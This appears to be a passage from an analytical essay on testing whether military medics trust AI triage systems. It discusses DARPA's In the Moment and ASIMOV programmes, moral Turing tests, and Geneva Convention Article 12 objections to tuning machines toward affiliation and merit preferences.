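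The study by Smith and colleagues does not establish when explanations help. They conclude that explanations help most when people already agree with the AI, but their estimates lean the other way. Compared with the button, having no explanation multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 0.64 when the choices differed and by about 0.90 when they matched. The difference between those figures could be chance (p = 0.36).

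In October 2025, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran a blind trial using DARPA's methods at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes how the laboratory measured participants' attributes at a desk and then in virtual reality. An AI system then played a lead medic whose priorities either matched or opposed the participant's. Participants reviewed this medic's responses and decided whether they would delegate to the medic. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI.

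The trial covered four attributes. Two of them, the patient's merit and affiliation, were also tested in the trial with 64 American staff, so comparing the two trials could show whether the American results hold in another country's forces. Dstl gave no results when it announced the trial in March 2026, and UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* reported that the analysis was still under way.

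### Moral Turing tests

Philosophers proposed blind comparisons of moral judgement long before In the Moment. In Alan Turing's test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (Allen, Varner and Zinser, 2000) considers a version limited to morality and points out that a machine could fail it by behaving conspicuously better than people do. The paper therefore suggests a comparative moral Turing test, in which a judge reads pairs of descriptions, one of a human's action and one of a machine's, with identifying details removed, and says which agent is less moral. The machine passes if judges do not pick it as the less moral agent more often than the human.

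Allen and colleagues recognised that this standard may be too low. If judges compare 100 pairs of actions and find the human less moral in 60, the machine passes, even if three of its other 40 actions were worse than anything a person would do. The test also requires only ordinary human conduct, which people may not accept as good enough from a machine.

Later experiments mostly compared moral writing rather than actions. In Aharoni and colleagues' study, participants who did not know the source rated GPT-4's moral explanations above those of undergraduates. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared the newer GPT-4o with a stronger human standard, the New York Times advice column The Ethicist, which a philosopher writes. American participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful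 and correct than the column's.

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, asked participants whether a response came from an AI and whether they agreed with it. Participants preferred the AI's moral assessments overall, but were less likely to agree with those they believed came from a machine. That is a good reason to keep delegation tests blind.

These results do not carry over easily to triage. The raters were members of the public, and they judged the quality of arguments about a problem in which they had no stake. A language model might win by writing clear and considerate prose, but that would not help a casualty it had wrongly left until last. In a delegation test, evaluators could show one group of medics only the decisions and another group the decisions with explanations. If a machine did well only when medics saw its explanations, its advantage would come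 from its writing.

### ASIMOV and the difficulty of a scenario

Judges may approve of a machine simply because the cases were easy. DARPA's ASIMOV programme aims to measure how hard the cases are. Its call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), asks contractors for numerical benchmarks of the ethical difficulty of a military scenario and the readiness of an autonomous weapon to act in it. The programme has two phases over 24 months and does not develop weapons itself.

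DARPA took the idea from technology readiness levels, a scale from the 1970s that describes how close a technology is to practical use. Contractors start from the US Department of Defense's five principles for AI, which require it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They break each principle into behaviour a tester can observe, then simulate many variations of a scenario and score what the weapon does.

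DARPA set three criteria for the benchmarks. Coverage is the share of scenarios and systems that a benchmark can score. Repeatability concerns how much the scores move when the details change slightly. Compactness means keeping 90% of the coverage with as few measures as possible. A benchmark could do well on all three and still rate every scenario wrongly. A mistaken benchmark might even score better on repeatability, if contractors take it to mean that small changes should barely affect a score. For example, when the soldiers in a convoy raise their hands to surrender, the scene changes very little, but attacking them becomes unlawful.

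*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and colleagues) describes a contractor team's scoring scheme. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, wrote the paper with two researchers from the contractor, Lockheed Martin, and one from Penn State. A score of 0 means that the proposed use is illegal, and 1 means that it meets the legal minimum, as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers stand for percentage improvements on that minimum. Letters mark abilities that go beyond the law, such as A for deliberately reducing harm to civilians.

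In their example, a drone finds an enemy convoy in a zone where it is permitted to attack, but a hospital, a block of flats and a stationary taxi are close by. The team would score the mission's difficulty and the drone's capabilities before the simulation, and the drone's behaviour during it. The paper gives no scores for this mission or any other.

Arizona State University's *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* announces another project, led by the University of New South Wales, and also reports no findings. Programme manager T. J. Klausutis said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible", when DARPA (2024) named the seven contractors that December.

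Disagreement among officers could be a rough measure of a scenario's difficulty. If 50 officers split evenly over one scenario and 48 to 2 over another, the first is probably harder. But officers may split because the scenario leaves out a fact, or agree because they share a prejudice, so someone would still have to examine their reasons.

### What a preference for delegation can establish

Even if experts reliably choose a machine in blind tests, they may be choosing familiar decisions rather than good ones, so the result alone doesn't show that the machine decides well. DARPA launched its In the Moment programme on the view that capturing how experts decide may be essential to making algorithms' choices trustworthy. But the programme's hypothesis is that people delegate to whoever shares their attributes. If that is right, the result depends on who takes the test.

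Suppose 80 of 100 medics favour casualties from their own unit and 20 are impartial. If each medic prefers the machine that resembles them, a partisan machine beats an impartial one by 80 votes to 20. If the proportions were reversed, it would lose by the same margin, although neither machine had changed. Turek wants the alignment score to establish "appropriate trust". That requires some standard besides similarity, because otherwise the partisan medics' trust in the partisan machine would be appropriate by definition.

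The delegate whose values are most similar to a medic's may not be the best one, even by the medic's own values. Suppose machine A has the same value ranking as the medic but misjudges casualties' conditions in 30% of cases. Machine B misjudges them in only 5%, but its value ranking leads it to a different choice in 10% of cases. If the medic would reject every decision affected by either kind of fault, and B's two kinds of fault are independent, the medic would accept 70% of A's decisions and about 86% of B's. Written probes cannot reveal B's advantage because they state the casualties' conditions for every decision-maker.

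*Position*, a 2026 paper, makes a better argument for similarity. It argues that AI systems for high-stakes decisions should reason much as their users do and report that reasoning faithfully, because this makes them easier to understand and more trustworthy. A commander who can predict how a machine will treat casualties can plan around it and is more likely to notice when it malfunctions. The commander can also take responsibility for the machine's decisions more honestly if he or she would have made the same ones.

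All of these benefits go first to the person who delegates. The casualties have no say in the test, though a badly wounded prisoner might well prefer a machine that nobody in the unit would choose.

### The Geneva Convention objection

The law of war already protects that prisoner. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention states, "Only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment". The article applies to wounded and sick members of the armed forces on either side, and forbids adverse distinctions based on nationality and similar criteria. Two of the four attributes that McVay and colleagues measured concern factors that this rule excludes.

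| Attribute | What a high score means | Relation to the Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation focus | The medic puts casualties with closer ties to their own unit first | Conflicts with Article 12 |
| Merit focus | The medic puts casualties who are less to blame for the situation first | Conflicts with Article 12 |
| Personal safety | The medic gives weight to their own safety when there is danger | No direct conflict, since it does not rank the casualties |
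| Search or stay | The medic looks for more casualties instead of staying with the current ones | No direct conflict, since the Convention requires both searching for the wounded and caring for them |

Measuring these tendencies breaks no rule, and an army has good reason to know about them. But the programme also tuned machines to match them, so a medic could come to trust a machine because it treats patients in an order that the Convention forbids.

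The programme would probably reply that attributes guide choices only among permissible options. Someone first removes every option that breaks the law or medical doctrine, and the medic's profile then determines the choice among the rest. Dstl describes affiliation this way, as a preference for someone from a similar military background when all the injuries are comparable. Cohn and colleagues also wanted doctrine to limit how far a system may follow a profile.

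The reply is right about how such a system should work. Real ties occur, something has to break them, and a designer can easily put a legal check before the profile. The scoring scheme by Arkin and colleagues has such a check, since an illegal use gets 0 whatever its other merits. But the reply does not fully answer the objection, even for ties, because Article 12 does not allow affiliation to decide who is treated first when the medical reasons are equal. If a medic always treats their own side's soldier before an equally wounded enemy, the enemy still waits because of nationality. Tossing a coin would avoid this. The objection is weaker when both casualties belong to the same army but to different units, because the Convention does not mention units.

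Exact ties are also rare, so designers would have to decide how close two casualties must be to count as equal. Suppose treatment would raise each casualty's chance of survival by between 0 and 100 percentage points, with every amount equally likely. If the machine treats differences of up to 5 points as ties, it will use the profile to choose in about 10% of pairs. With a margin of 20 points, that rises to 36%, and some casualties will die because they belonged to the wrong unit. A wide margin may fairly reflect imprecise survival estimates, but it also allows more favouritism.

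Some systems in this field have not applied such a check. In the example from *ALIGN*, the thief's injuries are objectively worse, but the system treats the other person first when it is set to favour moral desert. The example is meant to show that steering works. With a legal check ahead of the profile, the system would have treated the thief first, and the example would have shown no change.

The check would also change what researchers need to measure. Probes with equal injuries show which casualty a medic favours, but not how much medical need the medic would overlook to favour a comrade. To learn that, researchers have to offer choices in which the comrade is less badly hurt, and the highest scores then come from medics who made unlawful choices. Researchers don't need this information for a machine that uses affiliation only to break ties.

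A medic who breaks ties in favour of comrades affects only the casualties that medic sees, but an army that installs the same profile in every field hospital makes the habit a policy, and enemy casualties come second in every tie.

A simple solution would be to measure merit and affiliation but leave them out of the machine's targets. Evaluators could then check whether partisan medics would still delegate to an impartial machine. If they refused, the army would have learned about its medics but would have no reason to change the machine.

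### Soldiers' actual conduct as the standard

Arkin has long treated human conduct as a standard that machines should exceed. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argued that armed robots need not be perfect to be worth having, because they could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do.

Part of his evidence was a survey of US soldiers and marines in Iraq by the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team, which reported in November 2006. About 10% said that they had mistreated non-combatants, by damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect, and 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. Mistreatment was more common among those who were very angry, had seen heavy combat or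 had screened positive for a mental health problem.

Arkin concluded that a robot would have an advantage because it feels no anger and need not fire early to protect itself. This is plausible for abuses caused by anger or fear, but it does not help when the robot mistakes a farmer for a fighter. A robot without emotions also has no pity to make it hold fire. *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems* (Menon and Alexander, 2018) reports that machines would escape the stress that leads soldiers to break rules of engagement, but also that some critics argue remote drone operators become more willing to attack.

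The survey is also weaker evidence of conduct than it appears, because it relies on self-reports and some of those who had abused civilians presumably did not admit it. It also counts people rather than incidents, so it cannot give the error rate a robot would have to beat. Suppose each of 1,000 soldiers meets 500 civilians during a tour, and 100 of the soldiers each mistreat one civilian. The rate is one incident in 5,000 encounters. A robot that wrongly harmed someone once in 1,000 encounters would have five times the soldiers' error rate, even though "10% of soldiers" sounds like an easy standard to beat.

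Arkin took his rules for robots from the laws of war and did not propose training robots on soldiers' conduct. He used that conduct only to judge whether a robot would be an improvement. His argument therefore does not depend on soldiers behaving well, and it is stronger the worse they behave.

### Decisions made in calm

Menon and Alexander argue for a higher standard. A driver in a sudden emergency has no time to think, so people generally do not blame the driver for a wrong choice unless there was negligence. The developers of an automated car do not have that excuse, because they decide months in advance how it will react. Menon and Alexander suggest that the public may therefore expect the car to act acceptably "regardless of how a human actor might".

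They assumed that machines that keep learning in use would not be feasible soon, so developers would settle the car's reactions in advance. The argument needs some adjustment for a language model in triage, since nobody at the company considered these two casualties and chose between them. But people still chose the medic to copy, the attributes to include, the legal checks and the tests, and they had time to do it properly. A designer who enters a high target for affiliation therefore cannot plead exhaustion and fear, as a medic who favours a comrade under fire can.

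Arkin's comparison and the higher standard can both be correct, because they apply to different questions. Suppose that soldiers wrongly attack civilians in ten of every 1,000 engagements and robots do so in five, and that three of the robots' five attacks result from a fault that the developers knew about and could have fixed. An army that had to choose today would attack civilians less often by using the robots, but the developers would still be to blame for those three attacks.

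Lower total harm can also hide a shift of risk from one group to another, as in Koopman and Widen's examples. Menon and Alexander think developers must justify such a transfer explicitly. One way to limit it is to keep the distribution of risk that human decisions produce while reducing every risk, so that no group bears a larger share than before. Human conduct then serves only as a baseline for how risk is distributed. Developers should not worsen that distribution without a reason, though it may already be unfair.

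### Whether human conduct has moral authority

Wu and Lin's method for training machines assumed that most human behaviour is ethical, but the 2006 survey showed that this depends heavily on the circumstances. The conduct of trusted experts deserves more weight than average conduct. An experienced medic has seen which wounds kill and has learned from patients' outcomes, so a machine that disagrees with nearly all such medics on a medical question is probably wrong.

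Medics do not get the same kind of feedback on their values. A patient's recovery cannot show whether a comrade deserved to be treated first, so years of experience could strengthen the habit of putting comrades first without testing it. Experienced medics may still have thought harder about such choices than other people, and their reasons should be considered, but their choices alone are weaker evidence about values than about wounds.

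A medic may also have the authority to decide even without being right. When the law and doctrine leave two acceptable options, someone has to choose. The medic in charge has been trained and appointed to do so, and can be held accountable for the choice. This is probably the best justification for letting one person's value ranking settle a case. The justification depends on the medic's position, which a machine does not acquire by matching the medic's profile. Whoever puts the machine in charge has to give it that authority openly, set limits on it and answer for what the machine does.
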